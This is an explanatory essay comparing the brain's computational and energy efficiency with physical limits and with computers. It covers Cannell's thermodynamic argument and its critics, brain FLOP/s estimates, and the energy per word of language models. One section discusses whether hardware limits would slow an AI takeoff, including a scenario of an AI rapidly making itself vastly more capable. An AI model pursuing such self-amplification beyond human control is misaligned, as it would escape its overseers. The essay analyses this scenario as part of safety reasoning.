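Wiring seems to matter too. A 2009 study led by Martijn van den Heuvel used brain scans to measure whether regions communicated directly or through many others in between, and people with shorter paths had higher IQs. Emiliano Santarnecchi reported a similar result in 2014. Direct long-distance connections take up space and use energy, which is why large brains have few of them. "You pay a price for intelligence," Bullmore told Scientific American, because a brain can't simply minimise its wiring. If that is right, the brain evolved as a compromise between ability and the space and energy its wiring needs, and is not as capable as it could be. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and doesn't show how much wiring could be added before it stopped helping.

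Genetics supports a similar conclusion. Differences in intelligence are partly inherited, through a very large number of genetic variants that mostly have tiny effects, and no one has the favourable version of all of them. If the effects kept adding up, a person with every favourable version would be far more intelligent than anyone alive. Nobody knows whether they would, or whether some of the variants would cause illness or have other drawbacks when combined.

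Human brains also seem to have been still evolving in the recent past. Bostrom and colleagues cite evidence that genes involved in brain development were under strong positive selection, with new variants appearing within the last 37,000 and 5,800 years. But a gene can affect how a brain develops without making anyone smarter.

### What might a bigger brain do?

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram notes that artificial neural networks have gained new abilities as they have grown, and asks what would happen if brains grew while keeping their basic structure.

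His first suggestion is that they would hold more concepts. Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, and a larger brain might manage millions. Its owner could then say in one word what now takes a phrase. Technical jargon already does this on a small scale. It is quick to use, but it takes a long time to learn and makes slightly different meanings harder to express.

More working memory would also help. Adults can keep about five to seven items in mind at once, which limits how deeply they can nest one phrase inside another. People learned to fly helicopters by hand, but Wolfram notes that they never managed to control quadcopters until computers took over most of the work, because there was too much to adjust at once. Someone with a larger brain might be able to make all those adjustments. They might also know enough about very different subjects to notice connections between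 them, and follow longer chains of abstract ideas that build on each other.

Wolfram expects other limits to remain. Many processes are what he calls computationally irreducible, meaning that the only general way to find out what they will do is to run through every step. Brains rely on finding the exceptions, where some regularity allows a shortcut. A bigger brain could store and use more shortcuts, but it would have no advantage where none exist. (A faster brain would still help there, because it could run through the steps sooner.) Wolfram also thinks that people with more neurons would still have a single stream of thought, and that following several at once and merging them would take a different structure.

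These are informed guesses, and the comparison with artificial networks leaves out the fact that developers usually train larger networks on more data. A child with a brain twice the size would still have only one childhood's worth of experience to learn from, so some of the extra capacity might go unused, or might take decades of study to become useful.

### Which kind of optimum?

It is plausible that no small change to the human brain would have helped our ancestors leave more descendants. Several of the brain's physical features, such as the thickness of myelin and the width of the thinnest axons, seem close to optimal for their purpose. But some small changes would probably improve ability, because ordinary genetic differences already make some people much more able than others.

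The claim that no biological brain could do better has little support. Even the lowest of the size limits is twice the present volume, and none of the models allows for a new layout or for neurons that use as little energy as a pigeon's. It is harder to say how much better a biological brain could be. Brain size explains so little of the difference in intelligence between people that doubling it might bring only a modest gain, and Laughlin may well be right to expect diminishing returns for any brain made of neurons.

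None of this evidence bears on the claim that no physical device could do better, because all of it concerns animals.

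## How close is the brain to the physical limits of computation?

A synaptic operation in the brain uses roughly ten million times the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit. Some people nevertheless argue that the brain is within a factor of about ten of the best a practical computer could do. Both claims could be true, because a synaptic operation may involve much more than erasing one bit. But the second depends on what a practical computer has to use energy for, and several of its assumptions look wrong.

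### Twenty watts of bit erasures

At body temperature the Landauer limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit, so the brain's 20 watts would pay for

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second

The brain uses about 20 watts and probably performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second. Each operation therefore takes about 7 million to 70 million times the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, at body temperature. Lennie's estimate for a single successful transmission at a synapse, 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, is about 8 million times that limit.

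If a synaptic operation needed only one bit erasure, the brain would be millions of times less efficient than the Landauer limit allows, but nobody knows how many erasures it needs. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025) concludes that the brain reaches 79 percent of the efficiency allowed by the limit. It estimates that the brain performs 6.24 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations a second, at least 6,000 times the usual count of synaptic operations. At the Landauer limit, 20 watts is enough for about 1,100 erasures per floating-point operation, so 79 percent efficiency means that each operation needs about 850. The high operation count comes from Ma and Guo's theory of how small clusters of neurons might store information, and they say it is about a thousand times higher than earlier estimates.

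Carlsmith discussed the calculation with David Wolpert, a Santa Fe Institute professor who studies the physics of computation. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), Wolpert accepts the calculation as a rough upper bound on how many bits the brain could be erasing, but says a rigorous version would take a large research project. Landauer's argument concerns a drop in entropy at each step of a calculation, but a brain keeps taking in new information and does many computations at once, while its total entropy hardly changes.

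Wolpert expects the real number of erasures to be far below the bound, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon. Some biological processes come close to the limit. For example, ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins, use only about 100 times the minimum energy. Wolpert thinks neurons are probably much less efficient than ribosomes, but he doesn't know.

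The gap also depends on which of the brain's activities counts as useful work. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, measure how many new bits about its surroundings a system learns and keeps for each joule it uses. At room temperature the Landauer limit allows about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule. Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, estimates that a brain has 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses storing about 5 bits each, or 10¹⁵ bits. Even if all those bits were learned, a brain that used about 2 × 10¹⁰ joules over 32 years would have learned only 50,000 bits per joule, nearly 16 orders of magnitude below the limit. But the brain also uses that energy to see, move and plan, so this figure is no fairer than the others. Takahashi and Hayashi recommend such ratios only for comparing systems on the same benchmark, with the same rules for counting energy.

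### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Cannell thinks the brain should be compared with the best possible conventional computer, meaning an irreversible one, which discards information as it works and turns the energy of its signals into heat. All present chips and brains work this way. He concludes that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for a conventional computer of its size. He allows that it may be a few orders of magnitude from the limit if size can change, because a smaller brain would have shorter wires.

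His argument starts with reliability. Heat constantly jostles the parts of a computer, and if an energy barrier E separates a 0 from a 1, heat can carry the bit across with a probability of about e^(−E/kT). Engineers measure such energies in electronvolts (eV), where 1 eV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. At room temperature a barrier equal to the Landauer limit, about 0.018 eV, gives an error half the time. A barrier of 0.1 eV gives one about 2 percent of the time, and a barrier of 1 eV about once in 10¹⁷. Cannell therefore takes 1 eV, roughly 50 times the Landauer limit, as the price of a reliable bit. (He puts the error rate at 1 eV much lower, at 10⁻²⁵. By this formula that would take about 1.5 eV, which slightly helps his case.)

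Cannell then applies the same energy figure to wires, modelling a wire as a chain of tiles about a nanometre long that each receive the bit and pass it on. If every tile uses up to 1 eV, a wire loses about 10⁻¹³ joules per bit per millimetre, or a tenth of that with weaker signals and error correction. Wires on real chips use about this much. The brain has around a billion metres of axons and dendrites (the branches on which a neuron receives signals), and Cannell assumes that they carry 10 bits a second on average. At 10⁻¹³ joules per bit per millimetre, that gives a minimum of about 1 watt.

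Ten bits a second is plausible if neurons fire several times a second, as they do in the rodent energy budget. But in Lennie's human energy budget they fire only 0.16 times a second, which at 2 bits a spike is 0.32 bits a second. With that rate and Lennie's figure of 1.9 billion metres of axon in the cortex, Cannell's formula gives about 0.06 watts.

The synapses come last. Cannell treats a synaptic operation as an analogue multiplication, in which the size of a current represents a number. A current of N charge carriers, such as ions or electrons, is precise to about one part in √N, for the same reason as with ion channels. Eight bits of precision means one part in 256, so

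N ≈ 256² ≈ 65,000

which Cannell rounds to 100,000. At 0.1 eV per carrier, each multiplication takes about 10,000 eV, and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them a second take roughly 0.1 to 1 watt.

Cannell estimates that wires and synapses together need at least 1 to 2 watts. He puts the brain's actual power at 10 watts, half the usual figure, but either figure is within about a factor of 20 of his minimum. The apparent gap, a factor of tens of millions, shrinks this much because he assumes that every synaptic operation needs 100,000 carriers, each using several times the Landauer limit.

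### Does a reliable bit have to cost an electronvolt?

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, responds to Cannell. Its first objection is that a machine doesn't have to lose all the energy it uses to hold a bit. An electric car can recover much of the energy that an ordinary car loses as heat when it brakes. Similarly, a computer could protect a bit with a high energy barrier and recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Physics requires it to lose only kT ln 2.

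Cannell replied that present computers do lose all of it, and that the low figure applies only to an erasure that takes unlimited time or fails half the time. He is right about time, since the experiments on single particles approached the Landauer limit only when the erasure was slow. But a process that leaves the bit in the wrong state half the time hasn't erased anything, so he is wrong about errors. The bit's entropy hasn't fallen, and the minimum energy required is zero. The full kT ln 2 is the minimum for an erasure that always works.

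DaemonicSigil modelled the process in more detail in *time and energy costs to erase a bit*. Cannell objected that the model gave the average energy used over many erasures, whereas a logic circuit needs each one to succeed. The heat released does vary between erasures, and Physics World describes work by John Goold and colleagues in which any one erasure may by chance release much more than the limit. But a computer's power consumption depends on the average, so this variation doesn't raise the minimum.

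DaemonicSigil also questions why the multiplication has to be analogue. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers starts with 16 bits, and erasing all of them takes less than 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 eV.

| Energy use | Electronvolts | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at the limit | 0.02 | 1 |
| 8-bit digital multiplication (DaemonicSigil's minimum) | 0.32 | about 17 |
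| One reliable bit in a conventional computer (Cannell) | 1 | about 50 |
| 8-bit analogue multiplication (Cannell's minimum) | about 10,000 | about 500,000 |
| One transmission at a synapse (Lennie) | about 160,000 | about 8 million |

Cannell called the digital figure nonsense because it leaves out the wires and switches of a real multiplier, which would take up far more room than a synapse. The figure also assumes that the multiplier recovers the energy of its intermediate results. A conventional multiplier discards those results, so its minimum energy is higher, though nothing here shows that it is close to 10,000 eV.

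### Does a signal have to lose energy on the way?

Moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. The energy that sets it moving could be recovered when it stops. Cannell had already made an exception for light and for superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance. He considers light waves too large for the short connections on a chip, and superconductors impractical for the foreseeable future.

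Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, argues that even ordinary metal wires could do far better. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), he calculates that a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would be strong enough to stand out from the noise in a chip's wires. Chips use around 500 millivolts because transistors need that much to switch reliably. The energy lost in charging a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so the waste is a factor of

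(500 / 0.7)² ≈ 500,000

To avoid it, engineers would need either tiny devices that raise the voltage just before each transistor or a new kind of switch that works at a much lower voltage. Byrnes lists several candidates, some of which have been demonstrated in the lab. He thinks they are physically sound but doesn't expect manufacturers to adopt them soon.

A thick coaxial cable loses less energy per bit per millimetre than Cannell's proposed minimum for wires. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reports a calculation by a commenter called spxtr of the losses in 100 metres of this cable. If a transmitter puts in 1 watt, 94 milliwatts reach the far end and the rest becomes heat. In theory the cable could carry 160 billion bits a second, so it loses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per bit for each millimetre, about 200 times less than the lower of Cannell's two figures for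 wires. The calculation ignores the equipment at each end, and such a cable would not fit on a chip, but it shows that the laws of physics do not require the loss per millimetre that Cannell proposed.

Cannell seems to have based the tile model on a misreading of papers by Ralph Cavin, Victor Zhirnov and colleagues. One of Byrnes's commenters checked the papers and found that they use the energy per tile as a shortcut for estimating the energy needed to copy a switch's output to several neighbours in the densest possible chip. For long wires, the papers use the ordinary voltage formula that Byrnes uses.

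Cannell then said he regretted calling the limit "fundamental". He now describes it as a trade-off in which saving energy requires larger or slower wires. As evidence, he points out that axons and manufactured wires have similar losses despite being made of very different materials. By his figures, thin axons lose about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit for each nanometre, and myelinated axons lose about 5 × 10⁻²¹, close to a modern copper wire. Byrnes regards the match between the tile model and real chips as a coincidence, because his own formula predicts the chips' losses from their voltage alone.

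Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel was very sympathetic to Cannell when he announced the prize in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023). By the time he chose the winners, including Byrnes, DaemonicSigil and spxtr, he had become much more sceptical and thought the tile model was "likely invalid". He judged as a layman, but the physical arguments support his conclusion.

### Does a synapse need so many ions?

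Yudkowsky had estimated that the brain uses about half a million times the minimum energy, because neurons pump thousands of ions in and out of every stretch of axon and dendrite. In the prize discussion, a commenter raised the same objection about synapses. A spike releases about 10,000 molecules of transmitter, which the cell then has to take back up. Because every step wastes energy, the commenter doubted that such a system could be near a limit.

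Cannell answers that a synapse does several jobs at once. It stores a connection's strength, multiplies the incoming signal by it, amplifies the result and adjusts the strength as the brain learns. He compares synapses with artificial neural networks, which seem to need 5 to 8 bits for each weight to learn well. He also notes that the 100,000 carriers he calculated match the number of ions that cross at a typical synapse. Lennie's figures are roughly similar, since 160,000 ATP molecules can pump out about 480,000 sodium ions.

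The match shows that the ions could support 8-bit precision, but not that the brain uses it. In Lennie's budget, half of all spikes reaching a synapse release no transmitter. A synapse that fails to respond to half its spikes cannot be multiplying each of them to one part in 256, although it may be more precise when averaged over many spikes. Cannell cites measurements from the hippocampus that suggest about 5 bits. That precision would take only about 1,000 (32²) carriers, which would lower his minimum for synapses by a factor of about 60. Cannell acknowledges that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but thinks that the most precise ones account for most of the total.

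The computation a brain performs also differs from the computation needed to imitate it. A comment on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* points out that Carlsmith was careful to estimate only the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms well enough to do the same tasks. An engineer may need an 8-bit multiplication to model a synapse, but some other method might do the brain's tasks with far fewer operations.

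### Reversible computing

A reversible computer avoids the Landauer limit by never discarding information. An ordinary AND gate takes in two bits and gives out one, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs. A reversible gate's outputs always determine its inputs. One such gate leaves the first of two bits alone and flips the second only if the first is 1. Applying it twice restores both bits. If the second bit starts as 0, the gate turns it into a copy of the first, in principle with almost no loss of energy.

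Takahashi and Hayashi use this gate to show how easily energy accounts can mislead. A machine with unlimited blank memory could record any amount of data using almost no energy. But blank memory is itself a resource, and once a machine runs out, erasing used memory takes at least kT ln 2 of energy per bit. Their limit on learning therefore holds only for a machine that reuses its memory, when the energy needed to keep that memory blank is counted.

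Wolpert doubts that reversible computing saves anything, for a similar reason. The machine has to store enough information to undo its work, then erase that information and the old input before the next job. The physicist Charles Bennett described a partial way around this in 1973. The machine copies out its answer and then runs the computation backwards, which undoes the intermediate results instead of erasing them. Only the input and the answer are left to erase, so a long calculation with a short input and a short answer could save nearly all of its energy.

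Reversible computers are hard to build in practice. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) notes that practical limitations always cause some energy loss. Cannell writes that a conventional computer erases small errors at every step, whereas in a reversible one they build up until the machine uses energy to remove them. Reversible machines would also tend to be larger, slower and more sensitive to heat. In 2023, Cannell described the field as little more than one researcher, Michael Frank, and some graduate students.

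By the end of the exchange, Cannell accepted that a reversible computer could in principle use much less energy than a brain, and DaemonicSigil accepted that each bit takes about 1 eV with current technology. They still disagreed about whether "thermodynamic limit" is a fair name for a limit that a new invention could remove. DaemonicSigil's objection to the name is reasonable, because readers will take it to mean that no future machine could do better. It also remains unclear how many operations, at what precision, a mind needs, and how far ordinary irreversible chips can improve. Byrnes's low-voltage wires, for example, would not require reversible logic.

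### The cost of thinking a million times faster

Cannell also uses energy to explain why brains are so slow. An electronic brain with one component per synapse, each using as little energy per operation as a real synapse, would need power in proportion to its speed, because power is the energy per operation multiplied by the number of operations per second. Cannell takes the speed of a biological brain to be 1 kilohertz, about the fastest rate at which a neuron can fire.

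| Speed | Power | Time for an hour of human thought | Energy used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilohertz (brain speed) | 10 watts | 1 hour | 10 watt-hours |
| 1 megahertz | 10 kilowatts | 3.6 seconds | 10 watt-hours |
| 1 gigahertz | 10 megawatts | 3.6 milliseconds | 10 watt-hours |

The faster machines are just as efficient, because they use the same energy for each thought but in less time. An animal living on scarce food could never supply 10 kilowatts, but a machine on mains electricity could easily draw that much.

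The calculation assumes that no machine can use less energy per operation than a brain does, which is the claim in dispute. It also assumes that an operation takes the same energy at any speed. This second assumption favors the fast machines, because chips generally need a higher voltage to run faster, and each operation then takes more energy.

Cannell argues that heat would also be a problem, because a brain-sized machine using 10 megawatts would have a surface hotter than the sun's. But this assumes that the machine loses heat only by radiation. Critics pointed out that chips and brains lose most of their heat through contact with a fluid or solid. The machine could also be as large as a desk, since light is fast enough to connect its parts. Cooling it would take about 50 litres of water a second, with the water warming by 50 degrees. This would be difficult to engineer, but it is physically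 possible.

Present chips can't trade power for speed so simply, because they store most of their weights away from the circuits that use them. By Cannell's estimate, a single AI chip from 2021 could do about as many operations a second as a brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory. A thousand chips could hold a brain-sized network, but moving all its weights 3 centimetres across a chip would take about 3,000 joules, or 300 kilowatts if done 100 times a second. It makes more sense to batch the work, using each weight for many copies of the network every time it is moved. The thousand chips would then run a thousand copies at about brain speed rather than one copy a thousand times faster.

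Cannell argues that no superintelligence on conventional hardware could think much faster than an artificial brain on the same hardware. People can recognise what they see in 100 milliseconds to a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps of about 10 milliseconds each. He infers that brains already use close to the fewest possible steps. That may be true of vision, which evolution has refined for hundreds of millions of years, but it is much less convincing for newer tasks. Cannell agrees that brains are probably inefficient at multiplying large numbers.

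### Would a limit on hardware slow an AI takeoff?

If the brain were six orders of magnitude from the practical limit, chips that matched it could still improve a millionfold. That would take about 20 years at the pace of recent decades, though Cannell thinks AI systems that design better chips could make it happen much faster. If the brain is already near the limit, chips that match it have little room to improve, and he concludes that takeoff would be slower.

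This would follow if better chips were the main cause of a fast takeoff, but they probably wouldn't be. One early commenter on *Brain Efficiency* noted that a fast takeoff usually means one lasting days, weeks or at most months, which is too short to design and manufacture new chips. An AI could improve sooner, without more efficient chips, through better code, more or better training, or running on more of the existing chips.

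Cannell argues that evolution shaped the brain's learning methods along with its cells, so if it made the hardware efficient, it probably made the methods efficient too. He admits that this argument is "softer and less quantitative". It is much weaker than the one about hardware, because every animal benefits from energy-efficient axons, but hardly any of our ancestors benefited from proving theorems or designing computers. People with much the same hardware also differ widely in ability, which counts against the argument.

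Cannell has a weaker answer to the possibility of adding more chips. A commenter in the prize discussion calculated that electricity for a machine using 1,000 times the brain's power would still cost less than a minimum-wage worker. Such a machine would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs two dollars an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Cannell agreed that energy would not be the tightest limit on early human-level AI and pointed instead to the supply of chips, since Nvidia was making only a few hundred thousand of its best ones a year in 2023. A chip shortage could delay a takeoff, but that limit comes from manufacturing capacity and doesn't depend on how efficient the brain is.

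Another commenter compared brains with birds, which fly a long way on very little food. Aircraft use much more energy, but they are faster, and fuel is cheap. Someone in 1900 who expected air travel to require a machine as efficient as a bird would have been wrong.

Another route is to build larger machines. The critics asked why growth should stop helping at human size, given how much humans gained from having brains about three times as large as chimpanzees'. Cannell thinks the decisive change was language, which let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned. He expects a bigger brain to pick up more skills but not to bring another change of that kind. Even if he is right, a machine with many more skills than any person could still be very dangerous.

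The argument is strongest against the scenario Cannell says he mainly had in mind, in which an AI makes itself many orders of magnitude more capable within days, using the computers it already has or new ones built by nanotechnology. If chips can't get a million times better, most of that gain would have to come from software. But Cannell still expects AI to advance quickly. In 2022 he estimated that someone who knew the brain's remaining secrets could train 1,000 brain-sized agents on about 1,000 chips, in a month or less, for about a million dollars.

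## Do computers use more energy than brains for the same work?

Computers draw far more power than brains, but they finish some kinds of work much faster. A language model that serves many people at once probably uses less energy per word of ordinary text than the brain of a person talking. The brain probably still uses less energy per arithmetic operation, though estimates of its advantage range from almost nothing to a factor of 5,000. Training a large AI model takes far more energy than a person uses to learn, but one trained model can serve millions of people.

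### Megawatts against 20 watts

In November 2026 the fastest supercomputer in the world was LineShine, in Shenzhen, China. According to TOP500 (2026), which ranks supercomputers, it ran at 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on a standard test of solving a huge set of linear equations. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* gives its power as 42 megawatts, as much as 2.1 million brains use. El Capitan, the fastest American machine, was slower and drew 30 megawatts.

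If LineShine can do the work of thousands of brains, we should expect it to use more power than one brain. A fair comparison requires an estimate of how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do the work of one brain.

### What is a brain worth in FLOP/s?

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and tried several methods. The main one counts the spikes that cross synapses:

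10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes a second × 1 to 100 FLOPs a spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Many earlier estimates assumed around 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith uses a much lower rate, mainly because estimates of the brain's energy budget, such as Lennie's, imply that it couldn't sustain a higher one. One FLOP per spike is enough if a spike only adds a fixed amount to the next cell's voltage. Because a spike either arrives or doesn't, this takes one addition and no multiplication. The upper figure of 100 FLOPs per spike allows for the way a synapse's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds, which the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated takes 40 FLOPs to compute, and for anything else the simple model omits.

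A computer would also have to work out when each neuron fires, and the amount of computation this takes is less certain. The simplest standard models of a neuron take 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s each, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. The classic Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of different ions, takes about a million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹⁷ for the brain. Some researchers have trained artificial neural networks to predict the firing of a single neuron, and the most demanding of these take 10⁷ to 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ for the brain.

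It's unclear whether neurons need such elaborate models. A large network's success at predicting a neuron doesn't show that a small model would fail. In one study that Carlsmith lists, a very simple model, with a single non-linear step for all of a cell's inputs, predicted the cell's voltage with over 90 percent accuracy. But the cell in that study was a detailed simulation, so the result can't settle how complicated living neurons are.

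Carlsmith also looked at how much computing it takes to do the job of one part of the nervous system. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the work of the retina with a billion calculations a second, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight because the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 percent. These are estimates of how much computation would be enough, and the minimum needed could be much lower. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to span the river, though a better design might need fewer. Carlsmith isn't a neuroscientist, and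 warns that the experts who agreed to talk may lean towards low estimates.

Later work has not narrowed the range much. Ma and Guo's estimate of 6 × 10¹⁸ lies well above it. In 2015, the AI researcher Tim Dettmers had already argued for 10²¹, which he said would keep computers from matching the brain this century. *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near* replies that how much computation brain-like algorithms need is still an open question. A few of today's most brain-like programs take a lot of computation to scale up, but nobody has yet put industrial effort into making them efficient.

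Language models provide some newer evidence for the low end of Carlsmith's range. An ordinary model does about two FLOPs per weight for each token, so one with 100 billion weights that writes 100 tokens a second needs about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is near the bottom of the range. Such a model writes many kinds of text as well as people do, but it doesn't see, move or keep learning as a brain does, so it can't show that 10¹³ FLOP/s would be enough for all of the brain's work.

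### Operations per joule

If a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, LineShine can do the arithmetic of about 2,200 brains but draws as much power as 2.1 million, so it uses nearly 1,000 times as much energy for the same arithmetic. The ratio would be about 10 if a brain does 10¹³ FLOP/s, and about 100,000 if it does 10¹⁷.

The ranking test exaggerates the gap because it uses 64-bit numbers, while Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough to imitate a synapse. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* reports that El Capitan ran 9.2 times as fast on a test that allows less precise arithmetic for part of the work as it did on the standard test. AI chips gain even more because their circuits are designed for numbers with fewer bits.

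Olin-Ammentorp compares these chips with the brain by counting each spike at a synapse as one operation. At an average of 0.7 spikes a second, the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses perform 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The brain uses 20 watts, so it performs 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule. In a survey of 170 AI chips and systems, most fell below the lower figure, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers came close to it or passed it. Olin-Ammentorp expects the gap to close within about ten years if the trend in chip efficiency continues.

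At Lennie's rate of 0.16 spikes a second, the same calculation gives the brain only 0.8 to 8 trillion operations per joule, and the chips look better. On this measure, a brain that did the same thinking with fewer spikes would score worse unless its power use fell in the same proportion, even though it would be more efficient.

Sharma's (2026) estimate in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* is much less favorable to chips. It puts the brain 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude ahead in energy efficiency, or about 30 to 3,000 times, though the paper's own inputs give 50 to 5,000 times. Two choices explain most of the difference from Olin-Ammentorp. Sharma assumes the brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, 14 to 140 times Olin-Ammentorp's figure, partly to allow for processing in the neuron's branches and for slower chemical signals. Sharma also rates chips at 1 trillion operations per joule,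 an estimate of what they sustain in real use. Their advertised peaks are at least ten times higher and include multiplications by zero that the chip skips.

Pairing each count for the brain with each rating for chips shows how much depends on these choices:

| Brain operations per second | Chips at 1 trillion per joule (sustained) | Chips at 25 trillion per joule (4-bit peak, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
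| 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ (Olin-Ammentorp) | brain ahead 3.5 to 35 times | from chip ahead 7 times to brain ahead 1.4 times |
| 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ (Sharma) | brain ahead 50 to 5,000 times | brain ahead 2 to 200 times |

The sustained rating is the fairer measure for chips, because the brain's 20 watts also covers everything it does, including moving signals. Olin-Ammentorp's count is probably the better one for the brain, because it requires fewer guesses about what else a neuron computes. Using these two figures, the brain is roughly ten times as energy-efficient. Sharma also writes that a human cortex outperforms AI hardware drawing hundreds to thousands of watts at the same pattern recognition, but that claim is based on the operation counts, not on a test comparing the two.

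### Six joules a word

Operations are only a means of getting something done. Olin-Ammentorp therefore also compares the energy that people and language models need to produce words. At the usual 200 words a minute, a speaker's brain uses

20 watts × 60 seconds / 200 words = 6 joules a word

The figure ranges from 4 joules per word for a fast talker to 12 for a slow one. Olin-Ammentorp used public measurements of 12 language models on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips and assumed two tokens per word. This slightly overstates the models' energy use, because English usually takes fewer tokens. Even so, the models used clearly less energy per word than people did.

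The human figure is easier to dispute. Hard thinking raises the brain's power use by only about 5 percent, so if talking adds a similar amount, each word takes 0.3 joules of extra energy. Counting the whole body, at about 100 watts, gives 30 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp counts the whole brain because a speaker can't switch off sight, hearing or control of the body while talking. That is reasonable for estimating the energy needed to keep a speaker going, but not for estimating how much extra energy talking uses.

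Speech is also about the fastest way people produce words. A careful writer who finishes 500 words in an hour uses 144 joules of brain energy per word. Similarly, many language models now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, most of which the user never sees. A model that writes nine hidden words for every visible one uses about ten times as much energy per visible word. Neither figure is adjusted for the quality of the words.

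### Why the models need company

A language model's low energy per word depends on batching, which spreads the cost of reading the weights over many users. Olin-Ammentorp describes the relationship with a simple formula. If b is the number of requests in the batch, then

energy per token ≈ m + k/b

where k is the energy needed to read the weights once and m is the extra energy for each request.

Suppose that a model has 100 billion weights of one byte each and runs on H100 chips, each of which draws up to 700 watts and reads 3.3 trillion bytes a second. At full power, reading all the weights once takes about 21 joules. With a single user, the chips must do this for every token, which takes 42 joules a word at two tokens a word, or seven times the speaker's 6. With 50 users in the batch, this falls to 0.85 joules a word for each user, plus whatever m adds. Beyond a certain batch size, adding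 users saves hardly any more energy per word, because m makes up most of the total.

A brain's synapses both store and apply its weights, so it responds quickly and needs no batching. This matters a great deal for a robot, or for a model on somebody's own computer, because the next request depends on what has just happened and there are no other users' requests to combine with it. It hardly matters in a data centre, which usually has plenty of requests to combine.

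Brains also store far more than AI chips do. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses hold 4.7 bits each, or 59 to 590 terabytes altogether. The largest of the 170 AI systems held 288 gigabytes, so the brain stores roughly 200 to 2,000 times as much. Storing even 59 terabytes would take about 740 H100s, which would draw half a megawatt at full power.

A comment on *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* makes a related point about memory speed. A network with 10¹⁴ synapses has to fetch about 10¹⁴ bytes to use each synapse once, and Nvidia's RTX 4090, a good gaming graphics card, fetches only 10¹² bytes a second. The commenter concludes that the network would need 100 cards, however fast they do arithmetic. If anything, that is too few, because each card holds 24 gigabytes, so storing 10¹⁴ bytes would take more than 4,000 cards.

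All this assumes that an artificial mind needs as many weights as a brain has synapses. The largest language models have a little over a trillion weights, about a hundredth of the lowest estimate for the brain, and that is evidently enough to write well. The commenter grants that the brain may hold much less than 10¹⁴ bytes of real information, but argues that a network can't both run efficiently and store its knowledge as compactly as possible.

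### One memo, two hours

*Measuring the Environmental Impact of Delivering AI at Google Scale* (Google, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini apps uses 0.24 watt-hours, as much energy as a brain uses in 43 seconds. The 0.24 watt-hours covers the AI chips, the computers that host them, spare machines and cooling, but not training.

An office worker might spend two hours turning a long report into a two-page memo. The worker's brain would use 40 watt-hours, the same energy as 167 median prompts. A language model might write the memo straight from one prompt, reason at length first, or work as an agent, looking things up and revising over many steps. The table is based on illustrative assumptions that long reasoning takes 30 times the energy of a median prompt and that an agent takes 100 steps.

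| Who writes the memo | Energy |
|---|---|
| Person, brain only | 40 Wh |
| Person, whole body | 200 Wh |
| Model, one median prompt | 0.24 Wh |
| Model, one answer with long reasoning | 7 Wh |
| Agent, 100 steps at the median | 24 Wh |
| Agent, 100 steps with long reasoning | 720 Wh |

So a model that gets the memo right on the first try uses far less energy than the person's brain, while an agent that reasons at length at every step could use 18 times as much as the brain. The median prompt is also a poor guide to jobs like this, because a long report gives the model much more to read than a typical question.

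Somebody also has to check the result. Fifteen minutes of checking uses 5 watt-hours of brain energy, about 20 times as much as the single prompt. If the memo is useless and the person writes it anyway, using the model has saved no energy. If the memo is good, the saving may be larger than the table shows, because a 30-watt laptop would have used 60 watt-hours during the two hours of writing, more than the brain would have.

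### The energy to train a human

None of these figures includes learning. A person who lives for 25 years at 100 watts uses

25 years × 8,766 hours × 100 watts ≈ 22 megawatt-hours

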